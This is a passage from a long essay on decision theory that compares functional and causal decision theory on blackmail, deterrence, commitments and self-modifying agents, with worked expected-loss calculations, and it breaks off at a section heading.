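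Another reader suggested that the person holding the letter can't be sure she is real. She might be the blackmailer's model of the real person, in which case her refusal would prevent the threat. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could choose would make him hypothetical.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT always does better over a lifetime. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might well never have been born, so FDT tells him to have them. A causal reasoner with the same father has no children and a happier life. However, this comparison gives the causal reasoner the advantage of a father who followed FDT. If his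 father had also reasoned causally, he would probably not exist.

### Fair and unfair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some situations punish good reasoning. They imagine a rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor gave money only to people who follow this rule, they would get rich, but the rule would still be bad because it does badly almost everywhere else. But a causal reasoner who explains the success of people who refuse blackmail by calling them irrational is assuming that refusing is irrational, which is the question in dispute.

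Yudkowsky and Soares separate the two kinds of case by calling a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. A problem in which a mind reader fined everyone who followed CDT would be unfair, because a causal reasoner couldn't avoid the fine by acting differently. The blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail cares only whether his target will pay, not how she decides, so that problem seems fair. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory.

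Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the FDT agent always loses and a causal reasoner might not. It seems fairer to test the causal reasoner against a copy of herself. But they know of no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another.

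Schwarz also points out that the theories disagree about what an outcome depends on, so each side can apply the definition of a fair problem and reach the answer it already accepted. According to CDT, the outcome of Mechanical Blackmail depends partly on whether the program is already running, which the target can't control, so the problem isn't fair. According to FDT, whether the program is running depends on her decision procedure, so the problem is fair.

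### A bomb in the left-hand box

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) proposes a test that doesn't involve comparing winnings. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, someone who is certain what each of her options will bring should take the one with the best result. He thinks any acceptable theory has to respect this principle.

He argues that FDT violates it in a case called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left-hand box contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which she would take, and put a bomb in the left-hand box if and only if the simulation showed her taking the right-hand one. According to a note, the predictor expected her to take the right-hand box. The predictor is wrong once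 in a trillion trillion times.

CDT and EDT both advise paying the $100. FDT advises taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because if the agent's procedure chose left, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and there would be no bomb, so she would save $100. As a policy chosen before the prediction, taking the left-hand box is better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing $10^{26}$ dollars. MacAskill finds FDT's advice far less plausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends.

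Abram Demski, a researcher who works on updateless theories, replied that a decision problem should include an account of how people get into it. Bomb includes a predictor's error rate, so it describes a process that almost always ends differently. Demski would judge a policy by its results over the whole process. MacAskill objected that this means acting on out-of-date beliefs. Someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since found she prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answered that an updateless agent would choose hummus too, because the best policy from the earlier standpoint is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. Her policy can use everything she learns, and it leads to different acts from ordinary updating only in special cases, such as when someone's prediction of her response affects what she sees.

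Another reader noticed that Bomb leaves out what the simulated person saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, she would have taken it, so the real person would see a bomb only if the predictor had made a mistake. An updateless agent would then pay the $100, like everyone else. The case counts against FDT only if the simulation also showed a bomb.

MacAskill also objects that FDT would seldom give the advice its supporters want. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Since he hasn't modelled anyone's decision procedure, an FDT agent would treat his prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes. By the same reasoning, the agent would pay a blackmailer who had picked her because most people in her profession pay.

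### Judging the act and the disposition separately

MacAskill agrees that it can be good to be someone who refuses, but he denies that a good disposition makes the acts it leads to rational. In his view, CDT can evaluate anything that has effects, including characters and rules as well as acts. If other people can tell what someone is like, a disposition to refuse blackmail may have the best effects, and then she should have it. If a threat arrives anyway, paying has the best effects, so paying is the right act. These judgements don't contradict each other, because the first is about her disposition and the second is about her act.

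MacAskill thinks that CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue about which procedure an agent should run. He compares this difference to chess, where checkmate decides who has won, but players do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early than by thinking only about checkmate. If the question is which procedure to run, MacAskill expects the best answer to be much messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on what the world is like and how much computing power the agent has. Schwarz makes a similar point about an engineer designing an agent, and adds that a causal reasoner with enough pride would refuse blackmail too.

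### Nuclear deterrence

Philosophers were already arguing about dispositions and acts during the Cold War, and their main example was a nation that threatens nuclear retaliation. Such a nation resembles a person disposed to refuse blackmail, because each tries to influence someone else by being ready to do something terrible if the attempt fails.

In Kavka's *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), a nation can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since doing so would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might destroy the human race. Kavka argued that forming the intention can still be right. We normally judge an intention by the act it leads to, but this one also affects what the enemy does, and if it deters the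 attack, the nation never has to retaliate.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains*, describes two ways to avoid this paradox. Anthony Kenny held that forming the intention is wrong after all, and David Gauthier held that carrying it out is right. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, sides with Gauthier, arguing that if making the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. Dworkin places Lewis with Kavka, among those who treat whether to threaten and whether to retaliate as separate questions.

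Derek Parfit also kept the questions separate. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time, so threats no longer affect him. Taking the drug is rational because it leaves the robber with no reason to carry out his threat, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called this "rational irrationality", and his view, like MacAskill's, does not change CDT's advice about acts.

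Kavka also thought that a rational and moral agent can't simply decide to intend to retaliate. She knows she would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, so she can't rationally intend to do it. She can promise herself that she will, but this is only an attempt to form the intention. To succeed, she would have to make herself less rational or less moral. A causal reasoner who resolves to refuse all future blackmail has a similar difficulty if she knows that paying will look better when the letter arrives.

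Gauthier took this difficulty as evidence that the ordinary view of reasons is mistaken. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994), two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The first farmer's crops ripen a week earlier, and he is about to retire to Florida, so he gains nothing by returning help once he has received it. The other farmer therefore won't help him unless he can sincerely assure her that he will help her in return. He can't do this if he believes he will have better reason not to help when the time comes. In that case, both harvest alone and do worse.

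One could say, as Lewis said about Newcomb's problem, that the farmer does as well as a rational person can in his situation. Gauthier answers that the farmer can return the help, because being rational doesn't limit what someone can do the way being a poor liar might. He concludes that if the farmer thinks he has reason not to return it, and foreseeably does worse as a result, the farmer has misunderstood his reasons. On Gauthier's view, the farmer should return the help because doing so is part of the best whole course of action he could have chosen.

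Gauthier originally applied this argument to both assurances and deterrent threats, but by 1994 he defended acting on assurances only. A farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas a nation that retaliates after its threat has failed is worse off than if it had never made the threat. If this difference matters, FDT's advice to the traveller in the desert is easier to defend than its advice about blackmail. The traveller who pays the driver is better off than if he had never been willing to pay, but someone who refuses a blackmailer who misjudged her is worse off than if she had been willing to pay.

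### Is the missing ability to blame?

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne proposed another defence in 2004. They imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one after another, all within two minutes. She enjoys every piece, but she will have to leave Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, taking the piece in front of her adds to her pleasure and can't by itself get her expelled. So she takes every piece and loses Eden. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would have nearly all the apple and could stay. Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that nothing is wrong with her reasoning, and that rational agents who can't bind themselves can be exploited in some situations.

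Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it happens only to agents who can't bind themselves. This would excuse CDT in Mechanical Blackmail, where a causal reasoner would bind herself in advance if she could. It wouldn't excuse CDT in a version of Newcomb's problem where the prediction came before the agent was born, because she could never have bound herself in time.

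Meacham rejects the principle. An agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem, and doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one. The excuse would work if no decision rule could avoid the bad result without binding. But some rules can, including one that Meacham calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do. Let a strategy $S$ specify an act for every situation she might face. Its value is

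$$\mathrm{CoEU}(S)=\sum_i ic(w_i : S)\,iu(w_i)$$

Here $ic(w_i : S)$ is the probability she initially gave to the possible world $w_i$ on the supposition that she follows $S$, and $iu(w_i)$ is the utility she initially gave to that world. She finds the best strategy and takes the action it assigns to her present situation. The rule has a causal and an evidential version, depending on how she makes the supposition.

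An agent might ask why her initial probabilities should matter when she now knows more. Meacham replies that the best strategy already takes account of what she knows, because it can recommend different acts after different discoveries. It is less clear which probabilities count as initial. Her actual first beliefs seem arbitrary, so Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. The rule also has odd results. It tells an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar to go there and not drink, even if she expects to drink once she arrives.

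### Plans and commitments

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice (1990) also requires people to act against their present calculations. A resolute agent carries out a plan because she has adopted it, even if she would choose something else if she were starting again. If she has decided never to pay blackmailers, she refuses when someone blackmails her. If she has never thought about blackmail, she has no plan to follow, whereas cohesive decision theory would still require her to do what she would have bound herself to do. McClennen, like Gauthier, denies that we should judge each act only by what it will bring about from now on. He disagrees with CDT about whether an earlier plan can be a reason to act when none of its remaining effects are worth having.

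A more recent proposal is to read FDT as a theory of what to commit to. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say FDT agents "always act as they would have precommitted to act". On this reading, CDT or EDT can still determine which act is best at the moment of choice, while FDT determines what someone should bind herself to do before she knows which problems she will face. She could commit now to doing, in every future situation, whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. She would then refuse blackmail and pay the driver who rescued her, without believing she could change the past.

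This proposal accepts that the best disposition is worth having, without assuming that every act it leads to is rational. In Bomb, someone who has made the general commitment still takes the left-hand box, but she can admit that she is keeping a commitment that has turned out terribly. Whether she could take the box depends on whether resolving to act is enough to bind her, which Kavka denied for agents who remain rational. People who decide at night to get up early sometimes do it, although they would rather stay in bed. Whether a resolution could hold when it meant burning to death is a question about psychology, and an agent that can rewrite its own code might have a more reliable way to bind itself.

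## What does refusal cost when the threat would have been made anyway?

A binding commitment never to pay blackmailers protects someone only from those who take it into account. Suppose a man has stolen a file from a former business partner he hates. He will publish it unless she pays him, and he made this demand without considering whether she would. He is an unconditional committer, someone who makes a threat regardless of what he expects the target to do. Others do this by mistake, or because they follow a fixed rule, such as sending the same demand to every address on a list.

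If responsive threateners predict perfectly, a refuser receives threats only from unconditional committers, and she loses more by refusing each one than she would by giving in. Her policy benefits her only by deterring other threats, so, as in Bomb, it looks bad whenever she has to act on it.

### The break-even point

Let $r$ be the chance that a target meets a responsive threatener and $u$ the chance that she meets an unconditional one. The payment is $p$ and the harm is $H$. Assume that threateners do no harm once they have the money, and that responsive threateners never misjudge anyone. Someone who always pays loses $p$ to both kinds of threatener, while someone who always refuses loses $H$ to unconditional committers and nothing to the others:

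$$L(\text{pay})=(r+u)\,p \qquad L(\text{refuse})=u\,H$$

Refusing is better when $uH<(r+u)p$. Dividing both sides by $(r+u)H$ gives

$$\frac{u}{r+u}<\frac{p}{H}$$

The left-hand side is the proportion of unconditional committers among everyone who would threaten a payer. It doesn't matter how common threats are overall.

In Mechanical Blackmail, where the payment is $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, refusing is better only if fewer than 0.1% of threateners are unconditional. If the payment is $100 and the harm is $400, that threshold rises to 25%. The table gives the average loss per threatener in both cases.

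| Unconditional share | Pay $1,000 | Refuse and risk $1,000,000 | Pay $100 | Refuse and risk $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 250,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 40% | 1,000 | 400,000 | 100 | 160 |

These figures are based on every threatener demanding the same amount. Suppose instead that all of them threaten a loss of $1,000,000, but responsive threateners demand $999,000 from a causal reasoner because they know she would pay it, while unconditional threateners demand only $1,000. Refusing saves her $999,000 when it deters a responsive threatener and costs her an extra $999,000 when the threatener is unconditional. Refusing is therefore the better policy if fewer than half of all threateners are unconditional.

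### When threateners misjudge their targets

Real threateners make mistakes in both directions. As before, let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a responsive threatener mistakes a refuser for a payer and threatens her. Let $\delta$ be the probability that he mistakes a payer for a refuser and leaves her alone. The expected losses become

$$L(\text{pay})=\big(u+(1-\delta)\,r\big)\,p \qquad L(\text{refuse})=(u+\varepsilon r)\,H$$

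In the case with a $100 payment and a $400 harm, suppose 10% of threateners are unconditional and the rest recognise every payer. If these conditional threateners also mistake 5% of refusers for payers, a refuser loses $58 per threatener on average and a payer loses $100. Refusing remains better until the error rate reaches about 17%. The tolerable error rate is much lower in Mechanical Blackmail. If 0.05% of threateners are unconditional, paying becomes the better policy once the others mistake more than about one refuser in 2,000 for a payer.

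With no unconditional committers at all, this gives the earlier threshold for a blackmailer's errors, adjusted for the payers he overlooks:

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}<\frac{p}{H}$$

So refusing is the better policy only if threateners threaten payers more than four times as often as refusers in the $400 case, and more than a thousand times as often in Mechanical Blackmail. If threateners can't tell payers from refusers, either because they don't try or because their predictions are no better than guesses, they threaten both equally often. Refusing then deters no threats and only makes things worse.

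### Paying some of the time

The target doesn't have to choose between always paying and never paying. The graded refusal that Yudkowsky suggested for ultimatum games can also work against threats. If carrying out the threat costs the threatener $c$, the earlier condition for a profitable threat implies that she can deter a responsive threatener by keeping her probability of paying just below

$$\frac{c}{p+c}$$

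In Mechanical Blackmail this threshold is 99.9%, so she can pay almost that often and still make the threat unprofitable. If she meets an unconditional committer, she expects to lose about $2,000, compared with $1,000,000 if she always refuses. This smaller loss raises the break-even share of unconditional committers from 0.1% to about 50%.

But this works only if the threatener predicts her probability of paying very precisely. If he thinks it is 99.95% when it is 99.85%, he makes the threat. She also has to know how much he would lose by carrying out the threat. If he would lose nothing, any chance of payment makes the threat worthwhile, and she can deter him only by always refusing. She must also pay less often when he asks for more, or he will raise his demand.

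### Becoming unresponsive on purpose

A more obvious way to reduce the losses from refusal is to refuse responsive threateners and pay unconditional ones. Someone who could do this would lose only $up$, less than she would by always paying or always refusing. But her policy also changes how much a threatener gains by committing unconditionally. The table shows a threatener's gain against three kinds of target, assuming that responsive threateners predict perfectly.

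| | Target always pays | Target never pays | Target pays only unconditional committers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsive threatener** | $p$ | 0 | 0 |
| **Unconditional committer** | $p$ | $-c$ | $p$ |

Making himself unresponsive helps a threatener only against a target who refuses other threateners but pays those who commit unconditionally. He gains nothing by it if the target always pays, and he loses by it if she never pays. If every responsive threatener exploits her exception for unconditional committers, she loses $(r+u)p$, as much as if she had always paid.

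One commenter on *The Blackmail Equation* suggested narrowing the exception so that the countess would pay only irrational blackmailers whom nobody had deliberately made irrational. The baron would then gain nothing by making himself irrational to exploit her.

To follow this policy, she has to care about how the threat came about. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, calls agents "consequentialists" if they don't care whether someone's past malice produced the options they now have. A causal reasoner is a consequentialist in this sense. Once a program is running that will publish her secrets, its origin doesn't change what her payment would achieve. She therefore pays both a man who has always been spiteful and one who took a drug last week to make himself spiteful.

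The narrower exception depends on her being able to tell these two men apart. Suppose a threatener who has deliberately made himself unresponsive can pass as naturally unresponsive with probability $m$. Since she pays only if he passes, he gains on average if $m$ is above the same threshold, $c/(p+c)$. In Mechanical Blackmail his chance of passing would have to be above 99.9%, so even a poor test would deter him. If the payment is $100 and carrying out the threat costs him only $25, he gains on average if his chance is above 20%, so her test has to catch more than four in five such threateners.

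She can also make the opposite mistake and refuse someone who would have made the threat whatever her policy was. If she misjudges 10% of the people in Mechanical Blackmail who are by nature committed in this way, she loses an average of $100,900 each time she meets one, whereas paying every time would cost her $1,000 per meeting.

A threatener may not need to change his own character. He could hire someone who is already spiteful, like the sadist in Schelling's example, or bind himself without learning anything about the target. It is then unclear whether he counts as having deliberately made himself unresponsive.

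### Is a deliberate commitment still a response?

The best argument for refusing a man who has rewritten his own mind to exploit his target comes from Mechanical Blackmail. In that case, the target's policy can't influence the running program, but it did influence the blackmailer who started it. The man before the change is like the blackmailer, and his new mind is like the program. The target should therefore consider what he would have done before the change if he had expected her to refuse.

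This argument fails if the threatener never considered how this particular target would respond. Suppose a gang releases a program that will delete files worth $400 to their owner unless the owner pays $100. The gang has not studied any of the owners. It released the program because it expected more than 30% of them to pay, enough to cover its costs.

The gang's decision to attack depends on what a large group of owners would do, so no single owner could have prevented the attack by being someone who refuses. What functional decision theory (FDT) recommends depends on how many owners choose by the same procedure. If 80% of them do, and that procedure leads them to refuse, at most 20% will pay. The gang would have foreseen this and stayed away, so FDT recommends refusing. If half the owners would pay in any case, the gang releases the program whether or not the others would refuse, and even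 FDT recommends that the others pay.

DiGiovanni's objection to graded refusal, made in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also applies here because a threatener can refuse to adapt for the same reason his target can. If both sides hold firm, the result is conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, gives the example of two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of the same resource.

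Still, the threatener profits only if the target pays, while the target only needs him to leave her alone. If he expects enough refusals, he would do better to earn money some other way. This gives him a reason to check how targets will respond before he commits, though it does not guarantee that he will.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a capable agent does not need to commit before it has thought carefully. In many thought experiments, an agent wins by committing at once, but such agents are so simple that they are more like rocks than minds. According to this argument, a real agent can keep thinking until it has read and verified the other side's commitments, or until its own reasoning would take others too much computation to simulate, and neither deadline is urgent. DiGiovanni is less confident, because an agent with extreme enough preferences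 or expectations might reasonably risk a catastrophic conflict for the chance of a large gain.

Refusing may cost more than paying even if unconditional committers are rare. If 1% of threateners are unconditional, refusing is clearly better in the $400 case, but in Mechanical Blackmail it costs ten times as much as paying.

The threat may contain clues about whether the threatener has studied the target and may have predicted her answer. He is more likely to have studied her if the demand closely matches what she can afford than if thousands of other people received the same demand. But if she pays threateners who seem not to have studied her, those who have will send her a standard letter to hide it.

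Her own record of refusing is also evidence about who is threatening her. In the example where 10% of threateners are unconditional and the rest misjudge 5% of refusers, about 69% of the threats that reach a refuser come from unconditional committers. She could conclude that her refusal probably had no chance of preventing this threat, and so pay. But if she always reasons this way, she isn't a refuser, and responsive threateners who can predict her will start threatening her.

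### Telling threats from hard offers and warnings

A policy of refusing threats also needs a way to recognise them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. If the victim pays and the extortionist does no harm, both are better off than if the extortionist had carried out the threat, just as a buyer and seller are both better off than if they had failed to agree. Extortion and trade differ in what would have happened without the threat or offer. Someone who misjudges this baseline may turn down good trades, or pay extortionists who describe their demands as prices.

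Stuart Armstrong, who wrote up the story of the baron and the countess, tried to state the difference in *extortion and trade negotiations*. A threatener can either let some default outcome happen or make a threat, and the target can then surrender or resist. A threat counts as extortion if it meets these conditions:

- The threatener likes the target's surrender better than any other outcome.
- Surrender leaves the target worse off than the default.
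- Carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off than backing down, and worse off than the default.
- Carrying out the threat leaves the target worse off than the default.

Mechanical Blackmail counts as extortion if the default is that the blackmailer does nothing. The house buyer who bet that he would pay no more than $16,000 is harder to classify. If the default is no sale, his final offer is not extortion, because the seller would have accepted $15,000 and so is better off selling at $16,000 than not selling. But his bet meets all the conditions for extortion if the default is the sale at about $17,500 that they would otherwise have agreed on.

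Armstrong's *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* distinguishes extortion, threatening to hurt someone, from brinkmanship, threatening to abandon a deal with them. Armstrong considers extortion much more powerful because the default outcome is different. A seller whose buyer walks away still has a house she can live in or offer to someone else, but an extortionist can leave his target much worse off than if they had never met.

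The default can be unclear even when both sides have signed a contract. In *semi open thread blackmail*, a builder agrees to make a car for £100, but the contract leaves out the colour. Black paint costs £1 and green paint costs £150. The customer much prefers black but sees no need to say so, because the builder obviously won't choose the expensive paint. Suppose he threatens to paint the car green unless she pays £40 more. If the default is the black car they both expected, this is extortion. But the contract entitles her only to a car, so he might say he is selling her a choice of colour.

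Another test is whether the customer would have been better off if the other party had been certain from the start that she would refuse. This test doesn't require anyone to decide what she was entitled to. If the builder had been certain, he would have used black paint and asked for nothing, so refusing is the better policy. If a shopkeeper were certain that she would refuse to pay £40 for a coat she values at £60, she would go without the coat, so refusing is the worse policy unless he would have lowered the price.

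This test can still be hard to apply. Suppose a supplier's only customer tells her to cut her prices or he will buy elsewhere. If he has a better offer and would leave, this is a warning, and refusing loses her the business. If he would have kept paying the old price had he expected her to refuse, it is a threat that she could have deterred. He might use the same words in both cases, so she has to work out what he would have done if he had expected her to refuse.

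By this test, she should give in to the spiteful man with the stolen file, because he would have threatened her anyway. Most people would still call what he did blackmail. A target who follows the test refuses only the demands that refusal could have prevented, so she again makes an exception for unconditional committers and gives threateners a reason to become unresponsive.

### What evolutionary models show

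One way to try to avoid these questions is to let agents with different decision theories compete and see which do best. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) describes simulations in which FDT agents and causal reasoners played the prisoner's dilemma, Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and a beauty contest, in which players try to guess a given fraction of the average guess. FDT agents gained an advantage only if the agents could read each other better than chance. In the prisoner's dilemma, the advantage required an accuracy of about 65%.

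A simple calculation shows why a threshold of this size is plausible. Suppose two players get 3 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they betray each other, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 and leaves him with 0. FDT agents cooperate with anyone they take for another FDT agent, and they judge correctly with probability $a$. Causal reasoners always betray. In a population made up almost entirely of FDT agents, the average payoffs are

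$$\text{FDT agent: } 1+3a-a^2 \qquad \text{causal reasoner: } 5-4a$$

The FDT agents do better once $a$ is above about 63%. If half the population are causal reasoners, $a$ must be above about 68%, because the FDT agents more often cooperate with someone who betrays them.

None of the games in the simulations includes a threat, and predictions accurate enough to support cooperation can be far too inaccurate to justify refusing blackmail. A threatener who correctly identifies 65% of payers and 65% of refusers will threaten 65% of payers and 35% of refusers, so he threatens payers less than twice as often. In the $400 case, refusal is the better policy only if he threatens payers more than four times as often as refusers. An FDT agent who knew his accuracy would therefore pay him, as a causal reasoner would.

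Selection can also favour causal reasoning. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reports that Kimi K2.6, an AI model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory after reinforcement learning (training by reward) in prisoner's dilemmas against a twin. Training can have this effect if a model occasionally betrays its twin at random while the twin cooperates. Betrayal then earns a higher reward, so training reinforces it, although both would do better if neither betrayed than if both did.

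DiGiovanni argues more generally that even if a theory does better by its own standard of expected utility, agents who follow it won't necessarily end up with more resources. Refusing blackmail, for example, brings an agent more resources only if others notice that she is disposed to refuse before they threaten her.

In a population with threats, selection would also act on the threateners. In Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer who commits regardless of whether the target would pay loses money on average once more than about one target in a thousand refuses. If losses drive blackmailers out of business, these unconditional committers should disappear quickly. But payers do better than refusers until unconditional committers fall below 0.1% of blackmailers, so selection could remove the refusers first.

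## Can a causal reasoner protect itself by changing itself in advance?

A causal reasoner that sees a threat coming can protect itself by changing itself in advance. Suppose the stock-market system that Soares and Fallenstein describe learns tonight that the researcher with the virus will read its code tomorrow. If the system stays as it is, it will lose $100 million. If it rewrites itself tonight so that it would refuse to pay, he will read the new code and leave the system alone. The rewrite has an ordinary causal effect on what he does, because it changes the code he reads. The system would therefore pay up to $100 million to make the change.

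A causal reasoner can protect itself by changing itself in advance only if the change lasts. Arbital describes a causal reasoner who expects to face Newcomb's problem and pays $100 to have an assistant threaten to shoot her if she takes both boxes. Once the predictor has made his prediction, she would pay another $100 to make the assistant leave. Replacing her decision procedure works better than hiring the assistant, because she won't later want to undo the change. Arbital presents this as an objection to CDT, since an advanced AI that could rewrite itself would abandon the theory within half a second.

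### What would it turn itself into?

The system doesn't have to foresee each threat separately. It can install a general procedure called son-of-CDT, which is whatever decision procedure a causal reasoner would choose for its future self.

In Arbital's illustration, an agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am. Anyone who scans it at 8am will find the new procedure, so at 7am the agent can still influence what that person predicts. It therefore wants its later self to take one box if that person offers it Newcomb's problem, and to refuse if they threaten it. But the agent can't change what someone learned by scanning it at 6am, so it wants its later self to take both boxes from that person and to pay if they threaten it, even if they correctly predict how it will rewrite itself.

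Soares and Fallenstein show the same cut-off in a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 3 and the other gets 0.

1. The agent can rewrite itself.
2. Someone copies it.
3. Each copy can rewrite itself.
4. The two copies play each other.

At step 1, a causal reasoner binds itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and get 2 instead of 1. If it doesn't do this, each copy reasons at step 3 that rewriting itself can't change what the other does and would lower its own payoff by 1 either way. Neither copy changes, and each gets 1. The agent wants the same things at both steps, but by step 3 it can no longer change both copies.

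The table shows how an agent that rewrote itself at 7am responds to threateners who act only if they expect payment. The agent responds according to whether the threatener's decision depends on the rewrite, and timing is only a rough guide to that.

| What the threatener does | Can the 7am change affect him? | Son-of-CDT's response |
|---|---|---|
| Binds himself irrevocably at 6am | No | Pays |
| Scans the agent at 6am and relies on that scan alone | No | Pays |
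| Scans the agent at 6am and checks its current code at 8am | Yes | Refuses |
| Scans the agent for the first time at 8am | Yes | Refuses |
| Steals a 6am backup at noon and relies on it alone | No | Pays |

In the last case, the threatener gets his information after the change, but the information dates from before it. The agent could still protect itself by deleting the backup before noon, since that would causally affect what he can find out.

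### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed Retro Blackmail to exploit this gap. The demand is again $100 million and the harm $150 million. Events happen in this order:

1. The researcher gets a copy of the system's original code.
2. The system, which knows this, has a chance to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the system will have rewritten itself and whether it will pay. He releases the virus only if he is confident that it will pay.
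4. If he has released the virus, the system pays or refuses.

At step 2, the system has to consider what the researcher's model of it will do. Let $q$ be the probability that the modelled system leaves itself unchanged, so that he expects payment and releases the virus. A causal reasoner uses the same $q$ whether or not it rewrites itself, because nothing it does now can alter a copy he already has. Its expected losses, in millions of dollars, are

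$$L(\text{stay the same}) = 100q \qquad L(\text{become a refuser}) = 150q$$

Becoming a refuser is never better, and it is worse if $q$ is above zero, so the system stays the same. The researcher finds this reasoning in the original code, releases the virus and collects his $100 million. If the system is certain that he will do so, the system would even pay to stop someone else from turning it into a refuser. Soares and Fallenstein say it would pay up to $49 million, since losing $149 million in all is still better than losing $150 million.

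The system and the researcher's model are the same program facing the same choice. If that program chose to become a refuser, the model would too, and the researcher would not release the virus. An FDT agent takes this into account and refuses. An updateless version of CDT, which resists the ordinary threat, still pays here because it compares policies by their causal effects, and no policy it adopts now can affect the researcher's old copy.

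At step 2, a causal reasoner prefers to hand control to son-of-CDT rather than to a full FDT agent, even though FDT agents attract fewer threats. It assumes that its choice of successor won't affect whether the virus comes. If the virus does come, son-of-CDT would lose $100 million and an FDT successor would lose $150 million.

The Binding Principle can't excuse CDT here, because the system is able to bind itself and decides against it.

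### How often would the gap matter?

Few rivals are likely to have an accurate model of the system from before it changed itself. To predict from the original code what the system will do years later, the researcher might also need to know much of what it has learned since. If the system changes itself soon after it starts running, nobody has much time to study the earlier version, which gives it a reason to change early. Its designers can remove this weakness completely by building a refuser from the start, so that a stolen copy of the original code is also a refuser. Even designers who reason causally have reason to do this, because they choose before there is any code to steal.

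But a rival may not need to see the code. If he knows that the system began as a causal reasoner, he can infer that it became son-of-CDT, which gives in to people who rely on information from before the change. This works only if he bases his decision on that inference alone. If seeing a refuser's current code would change his mind, the system has a reason to become a refuser.

The system also has to recognise him. A causal reasoner treats him like an unconditional committer because no change it makes now can deter him, so the earlier break-even rule, payment divided by harm, applies. If the system can't tell such people from other threateners, it does best to refuse everyone as long as fewer than two-thirds of the threateners rely on old information. Someone with the original code could foresee this blanket refusal and would stay away too. But if he can show the system that he used only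 the original code, it will have reason to make an exception for him, and he can foresee that too.

A causal reasoner might also make a broad commitment before it knows which threats it will face. In the discussion of *Can you control the past*, an essay on decision theory, one commenter imagined two people who consider resolving immediately to take one box, in case they ever meet the predictor. The reply was that this protects them only if the predictor makes his prediction after they resolve.

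Committing early also means committing with little knowledge. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers agents that haven't thought of some relevant possibilities and may adopt a policy too soon because they fear others will commit first. It proposes that when such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it should revise its original probabilities to include that possibility and then reconsider its policy. Suppose a system commits to refusing every demand because it has never thought of gangs that attack without studying their targets. When it learns of such gangs, it could ask whether it would have chosen the same policy if it had thought of them at the start. A threatener may try to exploit this flexibility by presenting his own threat as a possibility the system had overlooked.

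DiGiovanni's point that refusal helps an agent only if others notice it in time applies to other commitments too, and *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that a causal reasoner can make any commitment that helps it in this way. A reader raised the case of a predictor who tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, he gives the agent $10,000, provided he predicts that it would have paid on tails. A causal reasoner who could commit before the toss would do so, because the commitment is worth $4,950 on average. If it had no chance to commit and the coin has already landed tails, it would just lose $100 by paying, and DiGiovanni sees no pressure to become an agent that pays then.

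The reader objected that an agent making all the useful commitments would in effect be following FDT. DiGiovanni replied that it would still differ from an FDT agent wherever its commitment couldn't influence anyone, and that making a commitment for its good effects is consistent with CDT. His reply is right about the coin toss, but the difficulty remains in Retro Blackmail, because the researcher observes the agent's original code. Designs whose original code leads them to refuse will lose less money to him. Competition between designs could therefore favour refusers, even though a causal reasoner at step 2 would never choose to become one.

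### Might the agent be the blackmailer's simulation?

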